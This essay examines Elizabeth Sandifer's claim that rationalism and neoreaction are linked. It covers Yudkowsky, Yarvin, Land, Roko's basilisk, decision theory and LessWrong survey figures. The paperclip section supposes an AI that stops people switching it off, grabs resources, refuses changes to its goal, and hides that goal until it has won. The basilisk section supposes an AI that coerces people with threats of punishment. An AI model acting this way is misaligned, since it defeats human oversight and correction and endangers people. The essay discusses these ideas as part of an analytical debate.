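# Elizabeth Sandifer on rationalism's link to neoreaction: Curtis Yarvin, Nick Land and LessWrong

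## Sandifer's claim and the three writers it joins

*Neoreaction a Basilisk* is a book of essays about the online far right of the 2010s by Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic with a doctorate in media studies. Its title essay discusses three writers together. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong and writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer, blogged against democracy under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. Nick Land is a British philosopher who left academic life and took up Yarvin's ideas. Yarvin and Land are the main writers of neoreaction (NRx), an online movement that rejects democracy in favour of monarchy or rule by a chief executive. Yudkowsky belongs to the rationalists, the community that grew up around his writings on reasoning and AI. Sandifer argues that the two groups overlap, and much of the dispute over her book is about what kind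 of overlap she means.

### The book

Sandifer came to the subject from cultural criticism. According to her biography on Eruditorum Press, the site she created, her earlier work includes TARDIS Eruditorum, a history of Britain told through *Doctor Who*, and Last War in Albion, a history of the rivalry between the comics writers Alan Moore and Grant Morrison. StoryBundle's page for *The Best of TARDIS Eruditorum* says she has a doctorate. She acknowledges that computer science is well outside her field. She uses a literary critic's methods, and the book's argument rests largely on her readings of texts.

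Sandifer posted the first excerpts from the book in April 2016. David Gerard (2016), who had spent six months editing it, announced its Kickstarter on 1 May. On the campaign's final day, Sandifer posted *The Last Neoreaction a Basilisk Post You'll Have To Read*, which gives the total as over $13,000. She also offered review copies to rationalists and neoreactionaries who wanted to attack the book. According to her account in *Basilisk a Reaction*, Yudkowsky responded by telling people to stop talking about the book, which he called only "[CENSORED]". Goodreads dates first publication to 24 June 2016, and owlectomy (2016), a blogger who had backed the campaign, had the ebook by mid-July.

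That version contained the title essay. The wider edition followed in late 2017. Her announcement, *Neoreaction a Basilisk: Book Launch*, lists seven essays. The added essays cover subjects including Gamergate, Donald Trump, the Austrian School of economics (in an essay written with Jack Graham) and the investor Peter Thiel. Only the title essay deals at length with Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land together.

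### Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land

Yudkowsky began as a blogger on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality that he and the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. He spun off LessWrong from it in February 2009. LessWrong's founding texts are his essays on cognitive bias and on weighing evidence by the rules of probability, but his larger worry is AI. He thinks a machine much cleverer than people could destroy humanity without malice, so it must be designed with the right goals from the start. He calls one possible goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what humanity would want after its values had improved. He also helped to create the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sandifer calls him an AI scholar without significant accomplishments in AI.

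Yarvin started his blog, Unqualified Reservations, in 2007 and wrote more than a million words there as Moldbug. Sandifer gave her fullest short account of his politics to Nathan J. Robinson, in *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, a 2022 interview for the magazine *Current Affairs*. She says Yarvin starts from an observation few would dispute, that at any time only a certain range of opinion counts as respectable. He argues that the press, the universities and the civil service, which he calls the Cathedral, set this range and push it steadily leftward. Sandifer objects that he leaves out finance, even though a billionaire can buy a social media platform outright.

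Yarvin's remedy is to run the state as a for-profit company. A chief executive would hold absolute power, and residents would have no vote. A board could dismiss the executive, but only to install another with the same powers. Yarvin once proposed Steve Jobs as ruler of a seceded California, and he also called for the Stuarts' return to the British throne. Sandifer reads both proposals as partly satire, meant to get attention, but insists that he does want rich elites to control everything. She is hostile to Yarvin, but others agree with her on the central point. In 2016, according to boundary 2 online, Yarvin defended the Moldbug writings as part of a mission to take democracy out of politics.

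Land took a stranger route to neoreaction. *Neoreaction a Basilisk: Excerpt One* places him in the 1990s at the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group loosely attached to the University of Warwick that mixed cyberpunk with French philosophy. He resigned from Warwick in 1997 and later moved to China, where he came to prefer Shanghai and began moving to the political right. His essay "The Dark Enlightenment" mostly summarizes Yarvin and comments on him, and its title became another name for neoreaction.

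On Sandifer's reading, Land is interested in exit, the right to refuse and leave. Yarvin reduces libertarian freedom to this right, and Land thinks the reduction shows what liberalism always was. Land doubts Yarvin's plans for government. Sandifer writes that Yarvin is a utopian and Land a pessimist who finds him useful. She also notes that Land's own position is hard to determine, because he uses the first person only once in his essay and never quite endorses Yarvin. Some readers wonder whether the whole essay is a performance.

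### Roko's basilisk

The word "basilisk" in the book's title comes from an episode on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko argued there that a benevolent future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but had not done enough to bring it about. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Roko's Basilisk* reconstructs the reasoning, which begins with a puzzle about cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the standard account, recommends it. That theory considers only what a choice causes. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, it will do whatever you do. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating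 is better. Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory to get cases like this right. An agent that follows it takes account of every other agent whose choice is linked to its own by shared reasoning, even if neither choice causes the other.

Roko noticed that the two agents need not live at the same time. Alice might live now, and Bob might be a program that someone will write later. Bob will treat Alice well if she left him money and badly if she did not. If Alice knows Bob's code exactly, she already knows this, so his threat can influence her before he exists. Roko then replaced Bob with a powerful AI that pursues CEV. Such an AI would do a great deal of good, so it would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all their spare income to reducing them. Since the threat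 works only on people who can picture the AI making it, Roko thought it would fall hardest on those who had thought the argument through. Reading the post was therefore supposed to put the reader in danger, which is why the idea is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile whose glance kills.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many retellings present his argument as an appeal for donations, the reverse of what he recommended.

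Roko's basilisk has the same structure as Pascal's wager, with an AI in place of God and donations in place of faith. Pascal argued that belief in God is the safe bet: a believer who is wrong loses little, while an unbeliever who is wrong goes to hell. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* sets this out case by case. Let p be the chance that the punisher exists, c what a person gives up by obeying, and L the loss if punished. Obeying is the better bet whenever p × L is greater than c, so if L is vast, even a tiny p is enough. But the basilisk has a weakness that the wager lacks. The AI's only motive for making threats is to change what people do, so it has no reason to threaten someone who would ignore it, whereas Pascal's God does not punish unbelievers in order to raise funds.

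Commenters on LessWrong mostly rejected the argument at the time, mainly because once the AI exists, torturing people for past stinginess uses up resources and changes nothing. Yudkowsky later granted that theories like his own weaken this objection, because an agent that keeps promises to the past might keep threats too. He relied instead on two other obstacles. No human knows a future AI's reasoning the way Alice knows Bob's, and an AI that could frighten people into paying would do even better by not carrying out the punishment.

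His first response had been less measured. He called Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years. In his comment, he said he wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. He later wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version correct, but had feared that some repaired version might work and saw no benefit to readers that could justify the risk. The two explanations are compatible, though he sounded more alarmed in the 2010 comment.

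The ban made the story famous. LessWrong's users could not discuss it on their own site, so for several years the main source was RationalWiki, a wiki largely hostile to Yudkowsky. David Gerard, later Sandifer's editor, was the principal author of its article. It is hard to establish how many people the post frightened, and none of the accounts cited here gives a figure. Roko mentioned one person at Yudkowsky's institute who had suffered terrible nightmares. In *Don't Read This Post* (2016), the anthropologist Beth Singler quotes a notice banning the topic, which said the post had harmed "at least some readers". The abstract of her paper *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* describes "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported that only a few people there seemed to take it very seriously.

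Sandifer took the word for her title. According to an Eruditorum Press podcast post, she modelled the phrasing on William Blake, whose *Europe a Prophecy* has a huge snake on its title page. She conceded that she was insinuating something by putting a piece of LessWrong lore next to the name of a far-right movement.

### What she claimed in 2016 and in 2022

That insinuation could cover three claims. The first is that rationalists and neoreactionaries share members, venues and funders. The second is that Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land share assumptions in their writing. The third, and boldest, is that rationalism leads people to the far right.

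These claims need different evidence. Names, dates and payments can establish whether the groups share people and money, but not whether one group produced the other, because a forum that tolerates unpopular ideas will attract people who already hold them. Shared assumptions may come from a common source. Both Yarvin and many rationalists, for example, started out as libertarians. Showing cause would require knowing what people believed when they arrived at LessWrong, what they believed later, and whether similar people who never went there changed in the same way.

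Sandifer has always made the claim about people. Her May 2016 post *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* names writers active in both circles, notes that Yarvin had commented on Overcoming Bias, and says that Thiel backed both him and Yudkowsky. She added that, according to people who had been there, a significant part of LessWrong was once openly neoreactionary and a larger part was willing to listen. She makes the claim about writing in the book itself, through close reading. Even there she distinguishes the groups somewhat, separating neoreaction "proper" from the broader rationalist movement in the first excerpt.

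In 2016, Sandifer did not assert a causal link between rationalism and neoreaction. She wrote that including Yudkowsky in a book that covers neoreaction no more makes him a neoreactionary than including the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon makes Land black. She came closer in 2022, when she told Robinson that the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander was "a gateway to outright fascist ideas". That is a causal claim, but only about one writer and his readers. She also said, without offering evidence, that Roko had gone on to become a fascist. Robinson, not Sandifer, made the general statement that the rationalist community "drifts into extremely bizarre and sometimes fascist beliefs", as part of a remark about the community's influence in Silicon Valley. Her reply, "Hugely so", addressed the influence, and she neither endorsed nor disputed his description of the community.

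Her tone changed more than her list of connections did. In the May 2016 post, she wrote that "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary" and that he explicitly rejects the philosophy. She had needed someone in the book who wasn't evil, and he was "one of the good guys", like Ned Stark, the honourable lord who is beheaded in *Game of Thrones*. She added that the basilisk had not frightened a huge number of people and that Yudkowsky did not believe in it. She still called him, with some affection, a crackpot and the leader of a cult.

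Six years later, in the interview, Sandifer no longer showed that affection. She said the basilisk had set off an "epic meltdown-panic attack" among "all of these AI cultists, broadly speaking". She now described Thiel's funding of Yarvin and Yudkowsky as part of a "network of people" who were gaining power and were "very, very scary". Near the end, she called everyone she had been describing stupid and evil, which on its face includes Yudkowsky.

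The 2016 post and the interview had quite different settings. The post was a considered written reply to complaints, including one from Yudkowsky, that the book smeared rationalists. Sandifer published it while raising money from readers who might have shared that concern. The interview was a podcast conversation with a sympathetic host, which the magazine later condensed, and both speakers were partly trying to be funny. Politics had also changed by then, with J.D. Vance, who had praised Yarvin's ideas, running for the Senate and Elon Musk buying Twitter.

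Sandifer's harsher picture of Yudkowsky also appears in her prose, so loose talk doesn't fully explain it. The announcement for a book talk at NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge (2022) quotes her listing "a Harry Potter fanfic writer turned AI cult leader", meaning Yudkowsky, with Yarvin and Land among the forces arrayed against human survival. She did not call him a neoreactionary there or in the interview.

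## Evidence from the texts: shared assumptions and Land's idea of capital as an AI

Sandifer's claim about shared assumptions depends on how well her close readings fit the texts. She doesn't list the assumptions, and in her May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press she wrote that the book generally takes it as self-evident that its topics belong together. Readers have to assemble the argument from what she writes about each man.

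### Yarvin and the missing Marx

Sandifer calls Yarvin a failed Marxist in the sense that Jupiter is a failed star, with the right ingredients but too little mass to ignite. She told Robinson the phrase came from her co-writer Jack Graham. Marx asked why what passes for common sense in a society suits the people who run it, and he looked for the answer in who owns what. Yarvin asks nearly the same question about respectable opinion, but he leaves the people with money off his list of ruling powers. Sandifer thinks anyone who followed his opening observations with reasonable care would reach a useful diagnosis of what is wrong with the world, but Yarvin goes wrong before he reaches it.

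She backs this up with a word search. According to her first excerpt on Eruditorum Press, Yarvin mentions Marx 113 times and Hitler 469 times in more than a million words published as Moldbug. The Marx count includes uses of "Marxism" as a term of abuse, and she finds no extended engagement with his thought. None of the 113 mentions is in "Technology, Communism, and the Brown Scare", a late essay built around the slogan "America is a communist country". Yarvin says the slogan is true however one interprets it, but Sandifer points out that he never considers one obvious interpretation, that the country runs on Marx's principles.

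The word counts show that Yarvin rarely names Marx, but a writer can argue with Marx's ideas while discussing communism, Lenin or the Soviet Union. The Hitler figure may reflect little more than how people argue on blogs. The evidence for "no extended engagement" is Sandifer's own reading of the passages, which anyone can check. The zero is the most informative count because it comes from an essay where one would expect Marx to appear.

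Even Marx's absence has another possible explanation. Ratcliffe, in *Rebooting the Leviathan*, credits Sandifer with noticing that Yarvin cannot take Marxism seriously as an opponent. But he also describes Yarvin's own history of progressivism, which starts with Calvinists and Quakers, passes through the English Whigs and treats Marxism as an early phase of progressivism. If American communism descends from the Puritans, Marx hardly matters to it, so leaving him out follows from Yarvin's thesis. That thesis may well be wrong, but then Yarvin's fault would be holding it, not overlooking an obvious opponent.

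Ratcliffe adds his own distinction between three positions on Yarvin's blog. In 2008 Yarvin wants corporate city states, in 2009 he wants a vanguard party that would take over the government, and in a late post he expects any returning kings to come under the Cross. Ratcliffe says Land builds on the first position.

### Land, exit and Gnon

When Land summarizes the Cathedral, he adds some of what Yarvin leaves out by asking whom capitalists pay for political favours and what the favours are worth. Sandifer thinks this makes Yarvin look better than he is, since Yarvin avoids such questions because of his free-market economics.

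Sandifer reads Land's interest in the right of exit as starting from a narrow idea of liberty, as freedom from interference. A vote lets a majority interfere with everyone else, so someone who cares only about this kind of liberty has little reason to value voting. In *The Dark Enlightenment*, Land quotes a 2009 remark by Peter Thiel: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." Without the vote, people are left with the freedom to refuse the terms and leave, which an absolute ruler can grant as easily as a parliament can. This is why Land thinks Yarvin exposes what liberalism always was. Sandifer, more harshly, says this liberty amounts to choosing whatever comes after "or you can" in a threat.

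This is a convincing account of Land. In *The Darkness Before the Right*, an essay from Donald Trump's first campaign, MacDougald also concludes that exit is the only right Land thinks meaningful. Land's argument against liberalism is much weaker, because it starts by defining liberty so that voting cannot be part of it. Liberals who want a say in the laws they live under never accepted that definition. Exit also requires somewhere to go, and Ratcliffe objects that in practice none of us can leave.

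Land also gave neoreaction Gnon, his nickname for reality, from the phrase "Nature or Nature's God". The name refers to God, if there is one, or to whatever there is instead. Sandifer reads this as a compromise between the atheist programmers around Yarvin and the religious conservatives who were adopting him. Both groups could accept that people who ignore reality suffer for it, without agreeing on whether anyone had designed it that way. She also connects Gnon to Land's breakdown at the end of his academic career. In her telling, he came out of it having found Gnon, much as other people in such stories find God.

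### What the three men share

One pattern that recurs in these readings and in what Sandifer writes about Yudkowsky is the promise of an escape from received opinion. Yarvin offers readers a "red pill", the drug that shows the hero of *The Matrix* that his world is an illusion. Land's essay is partly a scandalous farewell letter to the academic left. Sandifer told Robinson that Yudkowsky teaches engineers they can stop making mistakes by using his "one weird trick" for thinking. The similarity is real, but it is weak evidence of a link because Marxists, evangelists and self-help writers make the same promise.

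The other pattern is reasoning that leads to a conclusion its author doesn't want to accept. In Eruditorum Press' *A Teaser For An Upcoming Project*, Sandifer describes a kind of philosophy that works like a horror story. The thinker flees one belief, rejects a series of others, and finally meets something he has to accept. On her account, Yarvin keeps putting off a confrontation with Marx. Land spent his career looking for the violent destruction of the self, found it in his breakdown, and then declined it. Yudkowsky developed a decision theory that led to Roko's basilisk, then banned discussion of it.

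Yudkowsky fits this pattern best, even though he says he never accepted Roko's version of the argument. Yarvin fits less well, because he never reaches the conclusion he is supposed to be avoiding. Land hasn't stepped back from humanity's destruction, though he may have stepped back from his own. A commenter on Sandifer's first excerpt made this objection, and MacDougald likewise says Land never really abandoned his vision of where capitalism ends.

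Her longest argument about Yudkowsky's ideas, in another excerpt on Eruditorum Press, concerns Newcomb's problem. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A being that is very good at predicting people has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both. Because the contents are fixed before the person chooses, taking both boxes always brings in $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Yet people who take only the opaque box usually leave with far more money. Timeless decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because it treats the prediction and the choice as two runs of the same computation.

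Sandifer argues that someone who lived by this theory would always be watching themselves from outside, wondering what the imagined predictor thought of their job, shoes and sexual tastes. She calls this "a self-imposed panopticon", after the prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. She compares it with the "dual consciousness" that Frantz Fanon described in black people who must also perform for white society.

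The theory doesn't require anything like this image. It differs from ordinary advice only when something is modelling the chooser, and nothing models most people's choice of shoes. The puzzle doesn't need a perfect predictor either, though Sandifer suggests that the obvious answer is to call perfect predictors silly. Suppose the being models the person's reasoning and gets the answer right with probability q. Taking one box is then worth q × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one box is worth more when q is above 0.5005. Sandifer's further claim that Yudkowsky wants the theory so that he can commune with a future AI-god is a guess about his motives.

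### Capitalism as an artificial intelligence

Land was writing about AI long before LessWrong existed. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona dates Land's essay "Machinic Desire" to 1993. In it, Land argued that capitalism only looks like a part of human history and is really "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence. In the rest of the sentence, reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he writes that the invader must build itself entirely from its enemy's resources.

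Land first gave *Meltdown* as a talk in spring 1994, according to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*. In Land's account, Renaissance calculation and ocean navigation combine, and trade takes off. Trade and technology then accelerate each other, and the social order crumbles. Eventually "markets learn to manufacture intelligence", while politics grows more paranoid and tries to regain control.

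As MacDougald explains it, a firm that won't build better machines loses to one that will, so the process happens without anyone intending it. Better machines help people design better machines, and the loop accelerates until intelligence no longer depends on human beings. Governments can't stop this, because a state that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. Land compares the campaign to halt AI to the Lateran Council's attempt in 1139 to ban the use of crossbows against Christians. Yarvin's Cathedral sets acceptable opinion, while Land uses the term for the sum of all political efforts to slow capitalism down.

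Carrigan (2021) quotes a summary in which capital becomes a planet-wide AI that, in hindsight, can be seen guiding all of history towards its own creation, "a bit like Skynet in the Terminator films". This is much harder to believe than the claim that competition pushes firms to automate. That claim is true, but competition is an ordinary cause working forwards in time, and calling the result an invasion from the future only describes the process from its end point.

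The Dangerous Maybe, in *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, reads Land's claim that capital is an AI literally. It argues that he takes "capitalism" and "artificial intelligence" to be two names for the same thing, which makes the claim close to a tautology. If so, no discovery about markets or machines could count against the claim, but it wouldn't predict anything either. Evidence could test a more modest version, that competition favours whatever increases intelligence fastest, whether or not people benefit.

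### The paperclip dispute

The modest version still conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which is central to Yudkowsky's fears. This is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It concerns what is possible, and doesn't imply that every goal is equally easy to build into a machine. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with formalising the thesis, and defends a narrower version on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. Bostrom warns against reading human motives into machines, as people do when they say a slow vending machine is taking a long time to think.

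The standard example is an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs metal and electricity, so it acquires them. It can't make paperclips if someone switches it off, so it prevents that. A cleverer machine would make more paperclips, so it improves itself. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out that subgoals like these help with almost any aim, and they are now known as Omohundro drives.

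Suppose the machine were offered an upgrade that would double its intelligence but make it indifferent to paperclips. It would refuse, because it judges the upgrade by how many paperclips would result. It would accept if the upgrade left its goal unchanged. This is why Yudkowsky expects that a machine could become enormously capable while its goal remained worthless. Such a machine could use people's atoms for something else without hating them.

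Land thinks that no such machine would prevail. In "Against Orthogonality", a post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes that Omohundro drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He says that everything else living things value began as a means to something and grew until it looked like an end. He therefore thinks a mind that could improve itself would pursue intelligence for its own sake.

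His case rests partly on competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent restatement, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle, but questions whether real training and competition would produce one. Suppose one machine puts all its effort into improving itself and doubles its capacity every year, while another diverts some effort to making paperclips and its capacity grows by 90 per cent a year. If they start level, the first machine is about thirteen times as capable after fifty years.

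But a clever paperclip machine could foresee this. It could wait until it had won before making any paperclips, and then turn everything into them. Until then it would behave exactly as Land's machine does, so competition couldn't eliminate it. Competition also requires rivals, and Yudkowsky worries that one machine will get so far ahead that it has none.

Land's other argument starts from a thought experiment about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. In a post called "Will-to-Think", Land changes the pill so that it makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. If Gandhi refuses, Land says, he trusts something else more than intelligence to tell him what is right, and he can't defend that choice by reasoning, because then he would be trusting intelligence.

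This argument is weaker than it looks. Gandhi could look for a safer pill, or first work out which changes to his values he would regret. He can also trust reasoning to tell him how to prevent violence without letting it decide whether he should care about violence. Land treats any reasoned objection as a concession, which makes his position very hard to argue with. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately impolite reply to Land, objects to positions that shield themselves from reasoned criticism.

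Pollack makes the most damaging point. He accepts that human values may have begun as aids to survival, but argues that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, such as human happiness or love of his neighbour. Land needs a reason, beyond the history of evolution, to treat intelligence as an exception.

Yudkowsky and Land both think that an optimising process that doesn't account for human interests could displace humanity, and that getting an AI to serve human goals is far harder than most people assume. Yudkowsky wants to prevent that displacement because he thinks it would destroy nearly everything of value. Land sees the growth of intelligence as what matters, and dismisses attachment to human purposes as "monkey business".

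### "Meditations on Moloch"

Scott Alexander's long July 2014 blog post "Meditations on Moloch" is a good test of how much this agreement means, because it discusses Land directly. Alexander takes the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for situations in which competition destroys something that all the competitors value.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each earns $1,000 a month but pollutes the water, which costs every farm $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that stops a farm's pollution costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, each farm makes $700. Then one owner switches his filter off. He makes $999 and everyone else makes $699, so others copy him. By the time 400 have done it, even the owners without filters make only $600, less than they made when everybody cooperated.

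This is close to the mechanism in Land's account of capitalism, and Alexander treats Gnon as another name for the same blind forces. He reads Land as saying that societies should obey Gnon or expect to collapse. Alexander draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that a society that sacrifices art, love and leisure to stay competitive has already lost what it was competing for. He wants the competition to end, and thinks the best hope is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to protect them.

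The post is stronger evidence for Sandifer's argument than a mere likeness would be, because it shows a prominent rationalist reading Land and using his vocabulary. But it also shows that someone can accept much of Land's account and reject his politics. The two men disagree about orthogonality, the idea that a superintelligence can have any goal. If that idea is correct, people might be able to give a superintelligence their own goals, whereas Land's view implies that it will discard any goals they give it.

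Alexander's solution, like Yarvin's, is a ruler whom the public can't vote out, although a board could dismiss Yarvin's. But Alexander, who had published the Anti-Reactionary FAQ the year before, wasn't proposing to give any human being that power.

### Resemblance and descent

Land's main texts on capital as an AI are more than a decade older than Overcoming Bias, so he didn't get the idea there. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* traces it to Kant and to libidinal materialism, Land's philosophy of impersonal desire. Overy (2015), in *The genealogy of Nick Land's anti-anthropocentric philosophy*, looks for the roots of "machinic desire" in psychoanalysis. Yudkowsky had other sources available, including the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an intelligent machine could design even better machines. Darwin is another common source. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality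 thesis*, a post on LessWrong, compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which a puff of wind will eventually knock over.

The premise also doesn't lead to any particular politics. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land discusses a 2013 manifesto by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who wanted to speed up technology to get beyond capitalism. Land calls their distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial", but they had started from many of his ideas and ended up on the left. Land and the rationalists did have contact, as his novella "Phyl-Undhu" also suggests, but that doesn't show that either side's politics came from the other.

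None of this settles whether AI is dangerous, since a fear can be justified even if it resembles a disreputable idea. Sandifer told Robinson in 2022 that Yudkowsky's scenario had nothing to do with anything happening in AI research. In May 2023 the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky right, but it shows that people at the centre of the field share the fear.

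## Evidence from people, money and surveys

Sandifer's May 2016 post on Eruditorum Press lists ties between rationalists and neoreactionaries, most of which are real. How much each tie proves depends on its timing and how many people were involved.

### Yarvin on Overcoming Bias

Sandifer told Robinson in 2022 that Yarvin won his first readers on Overcoming Bias. This is consistent with the dates, since Overcoming Bias was five months old when Yarvin began his own blog in April 2007. Comments he signed "Mencius" appear under Overcoming Bias posts from 2007 and 2008. LessWrong opened 22 months after Yarvin's blog, so it had no part in launching him.

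Yarvin also found early readers through sites other than Overcoming Bias. By 29 June 2007, a post on the economics site Econlib had quoted his blog at length. One commenter there had discovered the blog a few days earlier and was enjoying the archives. Another, who had been arguing with Yarvin in his comments section, felt "a bit overwhelmed" and hoped more people would turn up. So within three months Yarvin had an apparently small audience, and readers were finding him through economics blogs. Sandifer's statement may still be right about the very first readers, but it gives Overcoming Bias a larger role than the evidence supports.

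Yarvin's best-documented contact with that circle was a long argument with Hanson about futarchy, Hanson's scheme for government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets are used to judge which policies would achieve them. Yarvin wrote a 7,400-word attack on it. In *Reply to Moldbug*, Hanson called the attack "confused and rambling" but thought Yarvin had "passion and potential", and went through his points. Yarvin had argued that a market predicts well only if the real experts in it have much more money than the fools. Hanson answered that the fools' mistakes may largely cancel out.

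They then held a live debate. In *The Hanson-Moldbug debate*, Yarvin, writing as Moldbug (2010), described it as his first public appearance since a school quiz show in the 1980s. Hanson's *My Moldbug Debate* quotes the complaint Yarvin pressed afterwards, that manipulating the market pays whenever a player stands to gain more from a decision than they expect to lose on the bets needed to push the market towards it. This is a reasonable objection to futarchy, and a supporter of democracy could also have made it.

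Hanson, an economics professor, gave Yarvin, an anonymous blogger, some standing by debating him in public. But Hanson treated Yarvin as an opponent, and they were arguing about markets.

Sandifer also says that Yarvin rejects Yudkowsky with the passion of an "ex-believer", though she gives no evidence that he was ever a believer. TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous blogger who admits to strong opinions on the matter, says in *Reliable Sources*, a long article about David Gerard, that Yarvin wrote one post about LessWrong. In that post, Yarvin called rationalists humourless servants of power and renamed their site "Less Wrongthink".

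### Michael Anissimov and More Right

Michael Anissimov connects the two movements much more closely. He worked for years at Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, and later founded the neoreactionary blog More Right, whose name plays on LessWrong's. He also wrote *A Critique of Democracy: A Guide for Neoreactionaries*.

Anissimov told TracingWoodgrains that he started volunteering for the institute in about 2002, when he was nineteen. He began reading Yarvin around 2008 or 2009, but didn't discuss it with his colleagues because he feared that politics would overshadow the institute's work and alienate his LessWrong friends, whom he described as mostly classic Berkeley liberals. He spoke openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. Rationalists linked to More Right at first, then backed away as they found its ideas too extreme. By his own account, he became an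 outcast and had to make new friends.

Of the people Sandifer lists, Anissimov is the strongest evidence that rationalism leads people to the far right. He joined Yudkowsky's project about five years before Yarvin had a blog, and he started reading Yarvin while he was there. But he is one man, and the colleagues who shared his office and reading list don't seem to have followed him. He also kept quiet about his views, which suggests he didn't expect his friends at the institute to share them. All this rests on his own memory, which he gave years later to a writer who wanted to defend the rationalists.

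Sandifer's other example of someone active in both circles is a blogger called nydwracu. In the comments under her post, he made fun of her description of him and said that people on the alt-right kept getting angry with him for associating with "maybe 1/3 of the rationalists", the ones who hadn't blocked him. If his estimate is roughly right, he was a real link between the groups, but most rationalists had blocked him.

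### Thiel's money and Land's novella

Peter Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and backed Yarvin's software company. Sandifer joked that Yudkowsky and Yarvin shared a "PayPal mafia sugar daddy", but her post gives no dates or sums. Without them, readers can't tell whether the institute depended on Thiel's money enough for him to influence what it did.

Thiel also funded different kinds of work. The institute was a charity concerned with AI, and Yarvin's company was a business that might make a profit. Neither was a campaign against democracy, although backing Yarvin's company may have left him freer to write. Thiel was Facebook's first outside investor too, and that investment is not evidence of Mark Zuckerberg's politics. The shared funding is good evidence of what interested Thiel, but poor evidence that Yudkowsky and Yarvin had anything to do with each other.

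The tie to Land is through his novella "Phyl-Undhu", in which a character called Alex Scott voices a theory that Scott Alexander had offered about the Great Filter. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread across the stars. Since we see no such civilisations, at least one step on the way must be extremely unlikely, and people want to know whether humanity has already passed it. Sandifer adds that the novella includes a riff on Roko's basilisk.

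Land had clearly been reading rationalist blogs and expected some of his readers to get the joke. In the novella, Land borrowed from the rationalists, and a writer doesn't need a blogger's help or approval to put them in a story.

### Members' recollections

Sandifer's broadest claim about ordinary users is that LessWrong's neoreactionary contingent, and the larger group willing to hear it out, were "at the very least disproportionate" compared with the rest of the world. Her evidence is testimony from "numerous people" who had been active there. She doesn't name them but refers readers to a podcast with Gerard for the details.

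While LessWrong's 2012 survey was still open, a user asked on the site why Yarvin was so popular there. Others disputed that he was. One could remember only two loud followers of Yarvin, and suggested that they seemed more numerous because they questioned ideas that most people don't regard as political opinions, such as the idea that democracy is good. The user who had asked the question then admitted mistaking "a small but noticeable minority" for a consensus.

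Evans, who is critical of neoreaction, asks in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 6* why a site for rational thinking attracted far-right authoritarians who wanted a monarchy. He calls them a "tiny but thriving coterie", which fits both the users' memories and Sandifer's, depending on whether one stresses "tiny" or "thriving".

### The survey counts

LessWrong surveyed its users in most years of this period and asked about their politics in some detail. The table includes the figures from *2012 Survey Results* and *2014 Survey Results*, along with those for 2013 and 2016. It also shows how many users called themselves conservative in answer to the same question.

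| Survey | Label | People | Out of | Share | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Reactionary | 30 | 1,195 | 2.5% | 24 |
| 2012, more detailed question | Moldbuggian | 19 | 1,195 | 1.6% | 9 |
| 2013 | Reactionary | 40 | 1,636 | 2.4% | 16 |
| 2014 | Neoreactionary | 29 | 1,503 | 1.9% | 23 |
| 2016 | Neoreactionary | 28 | 1,515 | 1.8% | 38 |

The choice of denominator can halve or double these shares, though none of the calculations is wrong. In 2014, only 805 people were counted under one of the listed labels, and the 29 neoreactionaries made up 3.6 per cent of them. The 2016 figure comes from a table of charitable donations by political affiliation, which covers 1,515 people. Some accounts instead divide the same 28 neoreactionaries by all 3,060 respondents and get 0.92 per cent.

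By any of these measures, neoreactionaries were a very small part of LessWrong. A simpler question in 2014 offered five broad labels, and 39 per cent of respondents chose social democratic, 28 per cent liberal and 25 per cent libertarian.

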